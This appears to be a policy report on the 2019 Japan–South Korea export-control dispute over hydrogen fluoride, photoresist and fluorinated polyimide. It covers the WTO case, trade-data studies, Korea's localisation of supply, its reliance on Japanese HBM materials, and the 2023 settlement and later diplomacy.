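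One likely reason is that Korea's trade ministry conceded on the day of the filing that the removal had not tightened controls in practice, according to a newspaper report that CISTEC cites. Another is that Korea was a week away from removing Japan from its own list, so it would have had to challenge a practice it was about to adopt.

Korea's main claims fell under three articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on trade in goods.

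| GATT article | What it requires | Korea's claim | The Japanese answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A member must give all other members any trade advantage that it gives to one country | Japan withdrew bulk licences from Korea and kept them for other countries | Every export-control system, including Korea's, treats some destinations more favourably |
| X | A member must apply its trade rules uniformly, impartially and reasonably | Japan acted for political reasons and caused needless delay and uncertainty | Officials approved exports once they had confirmed a civilian use |
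| XI | A member may not restrict exports except by taxes or charges | A separate licence for each contract restricted trade | The licences let officials check the buyer and the use, and did not ban exports |

Korea's strongest claim was probably under Article XI, which names export licences among the methods a member may not use to restrict trade. Article I was more awkward. CISTEC warned that if Korea won on that point, countries outside Korea's own preferred list could bring the same case against Seoul. Korea would presumably have replied that a member may lawfully rank countries by risk but not by political grievance. In its complaint, Korea said that Japan had acted on "political considerations unrelated to any legitimate export control considerations".

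WTO rules require the two sides to talk before a panel can hear a case. Japanese and Korean officials held consultations in October and November 2019, without result. Korea could then have asked for a panel, but it paused the case on 22 November as part of the arrangement over GSOMIA.

### Korea's reforms and Japan's reply

During the pause, Seoul tried to remove Japan's stated reasons for the restrictions. The lapsed talks had resumed in December 2019. In March 2020 the National Assembly amended the Foreign Trade Act to give the catch-all controls an explicit legal basis for covering conventional arms, which METI had found missing. In May the trade ministry replaced its small export-control division with a full bureau to address the complaint about staffing.

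The Korean government then said it had dealt with every deficiency Japan had named, and asked Tokyo for a solution by the end of May. Japan gave no substantive answer. On 2 June Seoul announced it would resume the WTO case, and on 18 June it asked for a panel, according to Kim's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*.

Japan's trade minister, Hiroshi Kajiyama, explained the refusal on 30 June. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry Kajiyama* (2020), he acknowledged improvements but said Japan still had to check how well Korea's system worked in practice. He also said Korea had broken an understanding to settle the matter through dialogue, and urged it to suspend the WTO case so that talks could restart.

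Part of this was fair, since a new law and a new bureau do not prove that officials will catch illegal exports, and Seoul had demanded an answer within weeks of setting up the bureau. But Kajiyama did not say what evidence would satisfy Japan, or when it would decide. The complaints of 2019 had been about laws and staff numbers, which Korea could change and outsiders could verify, whereas a test of "actual operation" left the decision entirely to METI.

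This part of the dispute may matter most to an Assembly member considering an AI treaty, though the connection is an inference. The Assembly had changed Korean law to meet a Japanese complaint, but Japan did not restore South Korea's place on its list until 2023. A member who remembered this would have reason to ask for Japan's commitment before giving Korea's.

### Japan's security defence

Japan set out its defence at the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body on 29 June 2020. *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries* (antidumping.vn, 2020) reproduces the WTO's summary. Japan said that all the items had both civilian and military uses, and that it required licences only to check whether anyone might divert them to military use. It relied on Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception, and said that weaknesses in Korea's system remained.

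The most relevant part of Article XXI allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns trade in arms or trade in other goods to supply a military establishment directly or indirectly, or is taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations". Another paragraph of the article covers action under the United Nations Charter. CISTEC based its case on the military-supply clause and on UN resolutions that oblige states to control sensitive exports.

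Some governments have argued that the words "it considers" leave the whole judgement to the state concerned. The United States took that view when defending its own steel and aluminium tariffs, and said at the June meeting that the WTO was not the place to judge Japan's measures if they rested on national security.

A WTO panel had rejected this reading in April 2019, three months before Japan changed its licences. The case was *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, in which Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. METI's *Security Exceptions* summarises what the panel decided:

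- Panels may review a security defence, whatever the state invoking it says.
- Whether there is an "emergency in international relations" is a question of fact, and a panel can answer it objectively.
- A state has wide discretion over what its essential security interests are and what it needs to do to protect them, but it must use that discretion in good faith.

Russia won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency. The ruling therefore denied states unlimited discretion to invoke the exception but did not make it hard to use.

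Japan could not easily have argued that the panel had no power to review its case. As a third party in the Russian case, it had said that a state's discretion was "not unbounded". It had also proposed that a state should identify the security interest at stake and explain why its measure was necessary, although panels should respect sensitive information. These submissions appear in Jingyuan Zhou's note for the American Society of International Law, *New WTO Ruling on National Security in Qatar-Saudi Arabia Case*. According to METI, later panels have also held that they may review security claims.

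The emergency clause would have fit the dispute poorly. Japan and South Korea had not broken off relations, and Japan had argued in a case between Qatar and Saudi Arabia that even a break in relations did not by itself satisfy the clause. Japan could have cited North Korea as the emergency, but it would have had to connect North Korea to sales of photoresist to South Korean chipmakers.

That leaves the military-supply clause. Zhou points out that no panel had yet ruled on it. The clause covers trade carried on "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", but Korean firms bought the chemicals to make chips and screens. Japan would answer that a state can only find out whether a buyer has some other purpose by checking. That is a strong argument for having licences at all, and a panel would probably have hesitated to condemn a system that most advanced economies use.

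It is a weaker argument for singling out South Korea. *Japan's Measures on Export Control to the Republic of Korea*, a law article, says that a WTO panel might ask for objective evidence, such as an analysis of the faults in Korea's export-control system. METI had refused to describe the "inappropriate cases" on which it relied. The incidents that CISTEC found in public reports mostly involved hydrogen fluoride or goods outside the dispute, so they offered little support for the controls on photoresist and fluorinated polyimide.

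A panel might therefore have reached a different result for each chemical. The panel in the Saudi case had similarly accepted the security defence for measures that stopped a Qatari company from hiring lawyers, but rejected it for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company accused of piracy. Japan had suggested in that case that panels should sometimes judge a set of measures as a whole, an approach that would have suited Japan better in its own dispute.

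Japan's case was also weak on good faith. Another law article, *Who Violated International Law?*, notes the wide suspicion that Japan was retaliating for the forced-labour judgment, and the trade minister's tweets of July 2019 had listed that dispute among the reasons for the loss of trust. Korea would certainly have shown the tweets to the panel. Japan's best reply was that a government can have both a political motive and a genuine security concern, and that Japan had kept approving civilian exports. No panel ruled on the case, but the public evidence suggests that Japan had a good chance of defending the hydrogen fluoride licences and a poorer chance of defending the other two.

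### A panel without panellists

Japan blocked Korea's first request for a panel at the Dispute Settlement Body's June meeting, as WTO rules allowed. A second request succeeds unless every member opposes it, so the body established a panel on 29 July 2020. Thirteen members reserved the right to take part as third parties, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and the European Union (Raja, 2020, *Panels set to examine Indian duties on ICT goods*).

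Japan's mission in Geneva said it was deeply disappointed and accused Korea of challenging the basis of international efforts against the spread of weapons, Kim reports in *Japan "WTO Export Restriction Panel Established, Deeply Disappointed"*. It also countered with Korean officials' own repeated statements that the licences had caused no direct damage, such as halted production.

After the WTO establishes a panel, the parties must still agree on three people to hear the case, and there is no record that Japan and South Korea ever appointed any. No panel heard the arguments or ruled on the complaint, which Korea withdrew in the 2023 settlement.

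In 2019 South Korea blocked the arbitration that Japan requested under the 1965 claims agreement by not naming an arbitrator. A party cannot block a WTO panel this way, because if the two sides do not agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. Korea could therefore have forced its case forward, and the lack of any appointment suggests that it chose not to.

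Winning the WTO case might have achieved little for Korea. The WTO's Appellate Body had stopped working in December 2019 because the United States was blocking new appointments. As AP (2020) pointed out, Japan could have appealed against an unfavourable ruling and left the case unresolved. Japan had also declined to join the substitute appeal system that some members had set up. An open case, however, gave Seoul something to bargain with. This reading of Korea's motives is an inference from its actions.

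The case also gave Japan a reason not to talk. After the panel was established, Tokyo said that holding a policy dialogue with South Korea had become difficult, according to Deccan Herald's *Japan expresses regret over WTO panel on trade dispute with South Korea*. Japan wanted the case suspended before it would resume the dialogue, which it had said was the route to easing the controls. Korea had already suspended the case once, for six months, and wanted the controls lifted before it would do so again. Neither government moved first in 2021 or 2022.

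## What the restrictions did to supplies, and how far Korea still depends on Japan

Korean chipmakers kept producing throughout the dispute. By 2022 they had largely stopped importing hydrogen fluoride from Japan, but they still bought most of their photoresist there. Their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also depends on Japanese materials that the 2019 restrictions did not cover. People could weigh these facts differently and disagree about whether the National Assembly still has reason to fear Japan's export controls.

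### Dependence before the curbs

The Korea International Trade Association put Japan's share of South Korean imports in early 2019 at 94% for fluorinated polyimide, 92% for photoresist and 44% for hydrogen fluoride. The hydrogen fluoride share had been 72.2% in 2010, according to Wccftech's *Semiconductor Raw Material Import Critical For South Korean Industry*, so Korean buyers had begun turning to suppliers outside Japan long before the dispute.

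The two main studies of the dispute start from different numbers. They are Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2023) and Younghoon Kim's *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (2024).

| Japan's share of Korean imports | Trade association, early 2019 | Kim, January 2018 to June 2019 | Makioka and Zhang, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 92% | 93.6% | 88.0% |
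| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | 42.8% | 32.0% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | 44.6% | 21.0% |

The gaps come mostly from customs codes. All countries share the first six digits of a product's code, and each adds its own digits after that. Makioka and Zhang used six-digit categories, which let them compare Japanese and Korean records. But these categories combine chip-grade chemicals with cheaper products. China was the largest supplier in their hydrogen fluoride category, with 63% of Korean imports. Kim used Korea's ten-digit codes and got close to the trade association's figures for two of the three chemicals.

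Polyimide is the exception. Neither study shows what happened to it, because neither used a customs code that covers it alone. Makioka and Zhang used a category for assorted raw plastics. Kim used one that the international customs list reserves for acrylic polymers, a different family of plastics. Display makers mostly want polyimide as a film, so the trade association's 94% is probably the best guide to their position.

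### What happened to trade after July 2019

Makioka and Zhang used the monthly value of Japan's exports, by product and destination, from January 2017 to May 2021. They compared the change in exports of the three chemicals to South Korea after July 2019 with changes in exports of the same chemicals to other countries and of other goods to South Korea. A worldwide slump in chip production would also have affected chemical exports to other countries, and a general decline in trade with South Korea would also have affected exports of other goods there. Any change that remains after both comparisons is more likely to be due to the licences.

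The estimates are in logarithms. For hydrogen fluoride the figure was −2.111, and since e^(−2.111) is about 0.121, the value of Japan's exports was 87.9% lower than it would otherwise have been. The weight shipped fell further, by 97.5%, so the average price per kilogram rose almost fivefold. The remaining trade was therefore probably in the most expensive grades. In early 2021 exports were still about 85% below the 2017 baseline.

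Two tests support this result. The first found that it would hold even if some unrelated trend after July 2019 had been nine times as large as any seen before then. The second compared Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride with an artificial series that had tracked them before the curbs. That series was a blend of other imports, chiefly Chinese hydrogen fluoride and some Japanese inorganic chemicals. The real imports fell below it when the curbs began.

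Photoresist and polyimide, which the study combined, showed an estimated rise of about 45% instead, but a modest difference in earlier trends could account for it. The customs category covers every kind of photoresist, while METI's order mainly affected EUV resist, a point Makioka and Zhang take from earlier work by Hayakawa and colleagues on Japanese exports. The licences could still have caused a shortage of EUV resist, the kind that mattered most, without it showing in the much larger total.

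Korean buyers imported more from other countries, but some of the supply still came from Japanese firms. Imports of hydrogen fluoride rose by an estimated 144% from Taiwan and 282% from the United States, though the American imports had been worth less than $1 million in 2018. Japan's own exports of the chemical to the United States nearly doubled over the same period, so some of what Korea bought there may have been Japanese. Imports of the other two chemicals from Belgium rose more than fivefold. Much of this was photoresist for Samsung, which, as Kim notes, bought six to ten months' supply from a Belgian company owned by JSR of Japan. Customs officers recorded it as a Belgian import even though Samsung was still relying on a Japanese firm.

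Kim's study tries to explain why buyers treated the chemicals so differently. Imports of Japanese photoresist rose by 92% in July 2019, fell by two-thirds two months later and were back to normal within a year. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80% in the first month and stayed low. In Kim's model, it makes sense for a manufacturer who fears losing a supplier to hoard when Japan supplies nearly everything, and to switch suppliers when others already have part of the market.

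The model uses an estimate of how likely manufacturers thought a refusal was, which Kim inferred from the number of news articles about the dispute and calibrated to match later imports. The estimate peaked at about 45% in early August 2019 and was under 4% by late 2020. These figures are not measurements of what managers believed. More persuasively, Korean imports of some materials that Japan had not restricted shifted as the model predicted they would if firms expected Japan to restrict them next.

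Kim also writes that Japan applied no export restrictions in practice, which overstates Japan's leniency on hydrogen fluoride. According to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*, METI took weeks to approve the first shipments and months to approve the liquid form, for which it asked exporters for the kind of documents it required for countries under a UN arms embargo. Some of the fall counted in the model as buyers switching suppliers must have happened because Japanese sellers had no licence to ship.

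### Whether any chip line stopped

There is no evidence that any Korean chip line stopped. A year after the curbs began, Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* found little harm to production, although monthly imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen from $5.29 million to $680,000. Korean officials had said the same. Their account is fairly credible because, although Seoul had an interest in calming investors, admitting that factories were running normally did not help its trade complaint.

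Makioka and Zhang raise the possibility of less visible damage, estimating that Korea's imports of chip-making machines fell by 55% from the Netherlands and 73% from Germany. Manufacturers may have put off buying machines because they might not have the chemicals to run them. The Dutch figure is weak evidence for this. Dutch machines cost an average of $16.8 million each in 2018, so a few deliveries can change the total, and by 2021 imports from the Netherlands were back at their 2017 level.

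Some of the losses fell on Japan. Makioka and Zhang collected the accounts of four Japanese chemical companies with operations in South Korea. The parent companies' sales grew by an average of 16.3% in 2018, then shrank by 0.7% in 2019, 7.9% in 2020 and 4.8% in 2021. One company's sales fell by 27.4% in 2020 alone. Because they had only four firms and no comparison group, Makioka and Zhang say only that the figures suggest production in Korea was replacing production in Japan.

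### Korea's localisation programme

In August 2019 the Korean government named 100 strategic products, including the three chemicals, and promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to develop them at home. It wanted to secure supplies of those three within a year, from Korean factories or third countries. In July 2020 it extended the list to 338 products and promised more than 5 trillion won by 2022.

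In January 2020 South Korea's trade minister visited Soulbrain, a domestic chemical company that had learned to make liquid hydrogen fluoride with impurities of only one part per trillion. The ministry called this the first case of self-reliance achieved in response to the curbs, according to Asia Economy's *Korea Achieves First Self-Reliance in 'Hydrofluoric Acid'*. By September Samsung was using Korean-made hydrogen fluoride in part of its production.

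New factories seem to have contributed more to this than new research. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) followed listed Korean companies. Those able to make the controlled materials did not raise their research spending after the curbs. They bought more plant and equipment, which increased their capacity and then their sales. The paper also found no sign that the localisation subsidies led to more research, although companies became more profitable.

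One explanation is that Korean suppliers could already make, or nearly make, much of what chipmakers wanted, and the dispute persuaded chipmakers to buy it. That would explain why hydrogen fluoride supplies changed so quickly. It also suggests why the programme might do less for EUV resist, where Korean companies still have a technical gap to close. Min Gyo Koo is more critical of the programme, arguing in *Securitizing high-technology industries* that ideology rather than science drove its goals and methods.

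Import shares give a rough test of the government's claims. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell from 93.2% in 2018 to 77.4% in 2022, according to Asia Economy's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased* ("SoBuJang" is Korean shorthand for materials, parts and equipment). By 2024 it was 65.4%, according to SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025). SemiMedia does not name its source, but its starting figure matches Asia Economy's.

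The fall for hydrogen fluoride was much steeper. Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* gives trade association figures of 32.2% for 2019 and 7.7% for 2022. These understate the change because the 2019 figure includes six months of restrictions. Measured from 2018, the fall was probably about 34 percentage points. The Asia Economy report on SoBuJang lists falls of 34.2 points for polyimide and 11.4 for hydrogen fluoride, but the two figures are almost certainly swapped. If so, Japan still supplied more than 80% of Korea's imported polyimide in 2022.

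SemiMedia also reports that hydrogen fluoride imports fell from $160 million in 2018 to $60 million in 2024. The 2018 figure must cover all countries, since imports from Japan were only about $5 million a month just before the curbs. A fall that large while Korea's chip industry was growing is good evidence that Korean factories replaced imports, rather than just switching foreign suppliers.

Korea has made less progress beyond the three chemicals. A year into the dispute, Japan's share of Korea's imported materials and components had risen slightly, according to a Korean business association's report summarised in Kim Hyewon's *The Paradox of Japan's Export Restrictions*. Korean companies supplied about 22% of the country's chip-making equipment in 2011 and now supply about 20%, according to *낮은 반도체 장비 국산화율…'공급망 위기'다* (Electronic Times, 2026), which draws on conversations in the industry.

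South Korea makes about 30% of the materials, parts and equipment its chipmakers use. This estimate comes from an interview in *Korea makes world-class memory chips. Can its suppliers catch up?* (Moon Joon-hyun, 2026) with the head of the foundation that runs a new test facility inside a factory SK Hynix is building. Developing a machine and getting a chipmaker to approve it can take five or six years, partly because public laboratories often test on smaller wafers than the factories use. The new facility might shorten this by about a year.

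### Japanese companies in Korea

Import shares also don't reflect changes in where Japanese companies make their products. *Three Core Items under Strengthened Export Controls*, a teaching case on the dispute, describes how Japanese suppliers of the three chemicals moved production to South Korea or shipped from subsidiaries in China and Taiwan. This shift has continued, and in September 2026 the resist maker Tokyo Ohka Kogyo completed a 101 billion won plant in the Korean city of Pyeongtaek (Cheng, 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*).

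Mizuho Bank (2023), in *韓国向け輸出管理厳格化措置がもたらした半導体素材産業への影響*, thinks Japanese firms kept high world shares in liquid hydrogen fluoride and EUV resist partly because they had built supply routes that the measures did not affect. The bank expected Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to stay low even after the restrictions ended, since Korean chipmakers had little reason to go back to imports once they could get the same purity at home.

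For an Assembly member worried about Japan's government, where the resist is made matters more than the owner's nationality. METI can hold up a shipment leaving Japan, but it can't hold up resist that a Japanese company makes and sells in Pyeongtaek. METI still has some control, because the July 2019 order also covered the technology for making the chemicals. A Korean plant that needed a new recipe or a key ingredient from Japan could still have to wait for a licence.

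### Hydrogen fluoride and China

China's share of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports rose by 20 percentage points in the 18 months after the curbs, and Taiwan's by 10, according to Kim's customs data. But Korea's total imports of the chemical shrank so much that the value of those from China still fell by about 35%. The rise in China's share is therefore not clear evidence that Korea replaced its dependence on Japan with dependence on China.

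Makioka and Zhang's data on a broader category also provide evidence against a sudden shift, because China already dominated that trade before the curbs and the estimated effect of the curbs on Chinese shipments was small, about 7%. Their raw figures show that imports from China rose over the whole period from 2015 to 2021, while those in Kim's narrower category fell. The two results would be consistent if Korean companies had begun to buy more crude hydrogen fluoride from China and purify it themselves, as Japanese companies had long done. Neither study tests this explanation. If it is right, Korea has replaced Japanese refining with its own but still relies on China for the crude chemical, as both countries did before the curbs.

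In late 2026 China was a more immediate worry for Korean industry than Japan. Electronic Times reported on 1 December that Chinese export controls had limited supplies of germanium, gallium and yttrium, and that makers of lasers for chip factories could not get enough germanium parts. In July it had reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were planning to replace some Chinese machines with Korean, American or other ones in case the United States tightened its rules on China. A Korean government looking for safer suppliers therefore has some reason to stay close to Japan.

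### Japanese materials in HBM

Makers of HBM rely on Japan at several stages. The fullest account is TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025), which summarises a report by the news site ZDNet on the suppliers of SK Hynix:

- NAMICS, a Japanese company, is almost the only supplier of underfill, the resin that fills the narrow gaps between stacked chips.
- Shin-Etsu Chemical provides a large share of the silicon wafers. It has about 30% of the world market.
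- Most of the photoresist comes from Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, and the material that encases the finished stack comes from JSR and Asahi Kasei.
- DISCO makes more than 90% of the world's machines for grinding wafers thin and cutting them into chips.

Korean companies supply other important machines, including those that bond the chips together. Underfill has been harder to replace. A year after ZDNet's report, *한국산 HBM, 그사이 '한 줄'은 일본산* (이, 2026) reported that Japanese companies still supplied most of the underfill used in mass production. Korean firms had samples to offer, and large companies were developing their own, but chipmakers had been slow to change a process that worked.

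Korea depends almost entirely on Japan for EUV resist. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu together hold 97% of the market, SemiMedia reports. Samsung and SK Hynix had invested in Inpria, an American alternative, but JSR bought it, according to Jang in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*.

A large market share does not by itself give a government the power to cut off supplies. METI could act at short notice in 2019 because the three chemicals were already on Japan's control list. To restrict an unlisted material, it would have to amend the list or use the catch-all controls, which would be hard to justify for resin going to a memory factory. Of the materials HBM makers depend on, EUV resist is therefore the one Japan could most easily restrict again.

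### Little to fear, or a weakness that remains

A Korean legislator could conclude that the curbs failed and that Japan is unlikely to repeat them. No production line stopped, photoresist supplies soon returned to normal, and Japan lost most of a market that it will probably not recover. Members of the Diet whose districts include chemical plants might conclude the same. The Korea Economic Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in *Disrupting Supply Chains* that companies' efforts to protect themselves can end up hurting firms in the country that imposed the controls.

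The same institute cites Korean survey data suggesting that uncertainty over the supply of even small amounts of a specialised product can put a heavy burden on businesses that need it. Kim's findings about hoarding support that. Korean companies paid to stockpile photoresist, and apparently other materials, even though Japan kept approving exports. On this view, factories kept running because Japan chose to allow the exports, which it could refuse to do next time.

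The second reading is better supported where it concerns advanced chips. The 2019 restrictions properly tested Korea's ability to replace only hydrogen fluoride, the easiest of the three materials to replace. Japan supplied less than half of Korea's imports of it, and a Korean company could match the required purity within months. Nobody has tested how Korea would cope if Japan withheld EUV resist for half a year, and the suppliers Korea would need to replace are nearly the same as in 2019. Korea also has more to lose now, because chips rose from about 20% of its exports at the time of the dispute to almost half in October 2026, when they were worth $56.4 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026).

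In the central bank report behind those export figures, the main concern is dependence on the United States and Taiwan, rather than Japan. Shortages of key equipment and materials are one risk among several, alongside lower spending by American technology companies and falling memory prices. Korean policy still reflects the experience of 2019, though. The government now has offices that watch for supply problems, and a recent law on the chip industry makes stable supplies of materials one of its main aims, Electronic Times reported in August.

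An Assembly member could therefore argue in good faith that Korea should not accept limits on its most valuable industry while Japan remained free to restrict that industry's supplies. This is an inference from the trade figures, since no member has yet had such a treaty to debate. The argument would be strongest against a treaty that required licences for HBM exports, and it would weaken as more Japanese companies made their photoresist in Korea.

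## The settlement of 2023 and relations up to December 2026

The stalemate over export controls ended after South Korea changed presidents. Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative who took office in May 2022, wanted closer security ties with Japan and was willing to concede first on forced labour, which he did in March 2023. By the end of July, the two governments had reversed the main measures they had taken against each other since 2019.

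### Who moved first in 2023

On 6 March Yoon's government said that a Korean foundation would collect donations and pay the plaintiffs who had won damages from Japanese companies. The companies would not have to contribute. Soon afterwards Korea's trade ministry halted the WTO case, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to halt WTO dispute settlement process on Japan's export curbs* (2023). The ministry said the two governments had agreed to hold talks soon on undoing the changes of July 2019. It stressed that it had not withdrawn the complaint and would decide whether to do so based on how the talks went.

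Japan had insisted since 2020 that Korea suspend the case before any talks, and this demand had blocked progress for almost three years. Korea gave up little by agreeing to it, because it could still withdraw the complaint later in exchange for something.

Officials met from 14 to 16 March. On the last day METI announced that exporters could again use the special general bulk licence for fluorinated polyimide, photoresist and hydrogen fluoride. METI's statement, *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023), says it made this decision because Korea had improved its export-control authority and the way it worked, and because METI had confirmed that Korea "will announce the withdrawal of its complaint to the WTO".

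Korea announced that same Thursday that it was withdrawing its WTO complaint. The Korea Times' *Korea withdraws WTO complaint about Japan's export curb* puts the decisions in the opposite order, with Korea acting after Japan had promised to lift the curbs. Each government could tell its public that the other had made a concession, and neither had to wait more than a few hours to see whether the other would keep its word.

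METI's first ground is less convincing. Korea had made its reforms in 2020. METI may have learned something in three days of meetings about how the reforms worked, but its statement contains no findings and came only ten days after the compensation plan. The timing fits former Prime Minister Abe's account, in which he had linked the controls to forced labour, better than it fits Japan's statement to the WTO that the two were unrelated.

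| Date in 2023 | Step | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Compensation plan for the forced-labour plaintiffs | Korea |
| 6 March | Halt to the WTO case, with an agreement to hold talks | Korea, in return for talks |
| 16 March | Return of a bulk licence for the three chemicals, and Korea's decision to withdraw the WTO complaint | Both, on the same day |
| 21 March | Withdrawal of the 2019 notice to end GSOMIA | Korea |
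| 24 April | Japan's return to Korea's preferred list | Korea |
| 21 July | South Korea's return to Group A | Japan |

In 2023 South Korea cancelled its notice of withdrawal from GSOMIA, the intelligence pact with Japan. It had only suspended the notice in November 2019. Japan had no equivalent step to take, because it had never threatened to leave the pact.

Accounts of the March talks differ on the country lists. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials* reports that the two sides agreed to work to restore the listings promptly. METI's statement says only that the ministries would continue to discuss the subject. Korea then restored Japan to its list, and Japan followed almost three months later.

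Part of that delay was procedural, because Seoul needed only a ministry notice, while Tokyo had to ask for public comments and amend a Cabinet order. But Japan also took longer to reinstate South Korea than it had to remove it in 2019, about twelve weeks from proposal to effect compared with eight. The July step let Japanese exporters use the general bulk licence again and ended the catch-all controls for civilian buyers in South Korea.

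Whether Korea "moved first" depends on when one thinks the dispute began. Many Koreans would say that Japan started the trade dispute in July 2019 and later merely ended what it had started. The Japanese government would say that Korea had broken the 1965 claims agreement and was at last repairing the damage. On either view, Seoul took the first political risk in 2023 and Tokyo responded.

The exchange of 16 March was the closest the dispute came to the problem of two legislatures waiting for each other. The two ministries solved it by agreeing on both announcements beforehand and making them on the same day. Legislatures would find this harder, because neither government can promise even the month of a vote. This is an inference, since neither legislature voted on any step in the table.

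### The argument in Seoul over the compensation plan

South Korea's Democratic Party, then in opposition, attacked the plan at once. Its leader, Lee Jae Myung, called the plan the greatest humiliation in the country's diplomatic history. The party had a serious argument, because the Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to pay and the government was arranging for Korean donors to pay instead, without a new apology from Japan.

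The government replied that Japan would act only if Korea acted first. Foreign Minister Park Jin compared the plan to a glass more than half full and said that Japan's response would fill it further. Yoon told his cabinet on 21 March that Japan had already apologised dozens of times and would respond if Korea began removing the obstacles.

Events supported him on export controls, but less so on forced labour. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recalled in an August 2026 policy review that the foreign minister had welcomed the plan as a way to restore healthy relations. But the Japanese government let the companies decide whether to contribute.

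The plan became less popular over time. Sohn Yul, president of the East Asia Institute (EAI), a Seoul think tank, reported that 49.6% of Koreans in its August 2024 poll disapproved of their government's policy towards Japan, up from 32.3% a year earlier, while 34.5% approved. Respondents objected to the compensation plan and to Seoul's handling of a Japanese mine's listing as a World Heritage site. Conservatives were mostly positive about Japan and progressives mostly negative. Yet 41.7% of respondents had a good impression of Japan, then the highest figure since the polls began in 2013.

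Yoon lost office after declaring martial law in December 2024, and Lee won the election of June 2025. That August, just before visiting Tokyo, Lee told the Yomiuri newspaper that overturning agreements between states was undesirable. Many Japanese officials had expected him to reopen the settlement. According to their joint press release of 23 August, Lee and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba agreed to communicate more closely on subjects including economic security. Ishiba said that he upheld earlier cabinets' positions on history, including the 1998 joint declaration in which Japan apologised for colonial rule.

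A Korean analyst later summed up the Japanese mood about Lee as "relief" rather than "expectation" in the title of a piece for the Asan Institute, *‘기대’ 보다 ‘안도’… 이재명 정부 1년을 바라보는 日의 시선* (최, 2026).

Lee's decision to keep the 2023 plan is some evidence that a Korean commitment can outlast the government that made it. He had denounced the plan more fiercely than almost anyone, the National Assembly had never approved it, and he could have abandoned it without breaking a treaty. A Diet member could reasonably take this as a sign that a later Korean president would also keep an AI treaty, although it is only one case and the connection is an inference. The decision is weaker evidence of what Korean judges would do. The Supreme Court was still finalising awards against Nippon Steel in August 2026, despite the agreement between the two governments.

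### Summits and dialogues under Lee and Takaichi

Sanae Takaichi became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. She was a conservative with firm views on history and had often visited the Yasukuni Shrine, which honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. She and Lee met within days. They agreed to manage their countries' disputes through their own leadership and to keep relations stable, according to the foreign ministry's review.

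They met three more times in 2026. On 13 January Lee visited Nara, Takaichi's home region, having told her at their previous summit that he would like to see it (Takaichi, 2026, *Prime Minister Takaichi’s Remarks at the Joint Press Occasion with President Lee*). They agreed there that the relationship was strategically important and that they would continue "shuttle diplomacy", or regular visits in both directions.

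On 19 May Takaichi went to Andong, Lee's home town. Lee (2026) noted in *Joint Press Statement by President Lee Jae Myung* that no Korean and Japanese leaders had visited each other's home towns before. With the Middle East in turmoil, the two leaders discussed supplying each other with crude oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) in an emergency. They also planned DNA tests on the remains of Korean forced labourers from a wartime coal mine, according to New Kerala's *South Korea and Japan Strengthen Supply Chain and Energy Cooperation* (2026).

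The third meeting took place in Manila on 17 November, two days before the leaders of the United States, China and Russia were due to meet in Shenzhen. Lee and Takaichi called each other's countries important partners in supply chains and energy security, and Lee accepted an invitation to visit Japan in January 2027 (Yi, *Lee, Takaichi address upcoming US-China-Russia talks*, 2026). Lee also praised the growth of economic ties (The Korea Herald, *Lee, Takaichi hold summit amid record goodwill*, 2026), but his office named no projects or timetable (EconoTimes, *South Korea and Japan Agree to Deepen Energy and Supply-Chain Ties*, 2026).

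Officials from the two countries also hold an economic security dialogue that now covers the subjects an AI treaty would touch. The fifth session took place in Tokyo on 1 September 2026, between Lee's secretary for economic security, Kim Sung-yeol, and Takeshi Soda of Japan's National Security Secretariat. They discussed developing and protecting advanced technologies, including AI and semiconductors, as well as supplies of energy and critical minerals, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan hold economic security dialogue to discuss nurturing advanced tech* (2026). The only commitment the article mentions is to meet again in 2027.

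That is still an improvement on the years before the dispute. Japan's complaint in 2019 began with officials having stopped meeting in 2016. If both sides keep attending, a regular dialogue lets each raise a worry about diverted chemicals before it becomes a public accusation.

### The supply-chain arrangement of March 2026

The most specific document is the Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement, which the two trade ministers, Ryosei Akazawa and Kim Jung-kwan, signed in Tokyo on 14 March 2026. An official fact sheet, METI's *Japan–Republic of Korea Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement* (2026), sets out its main terms:

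- Either ministry will, if necessary, notify the other when it sees signs of a disruption.
- Once a disruption has happened, either can ask for an emergency meeting, and the two will hold it within five days "unless a valid reason prevents it".
- Both will "endeavor to minimize unnecessary restrictions or impediments to trade" that affect supply chains. Either can ask for consultations about such a restriction and must have a reasonable chance to comment.
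- The ministries will also cooperate on critical minerals, LNG and the effects of changes in world trade.

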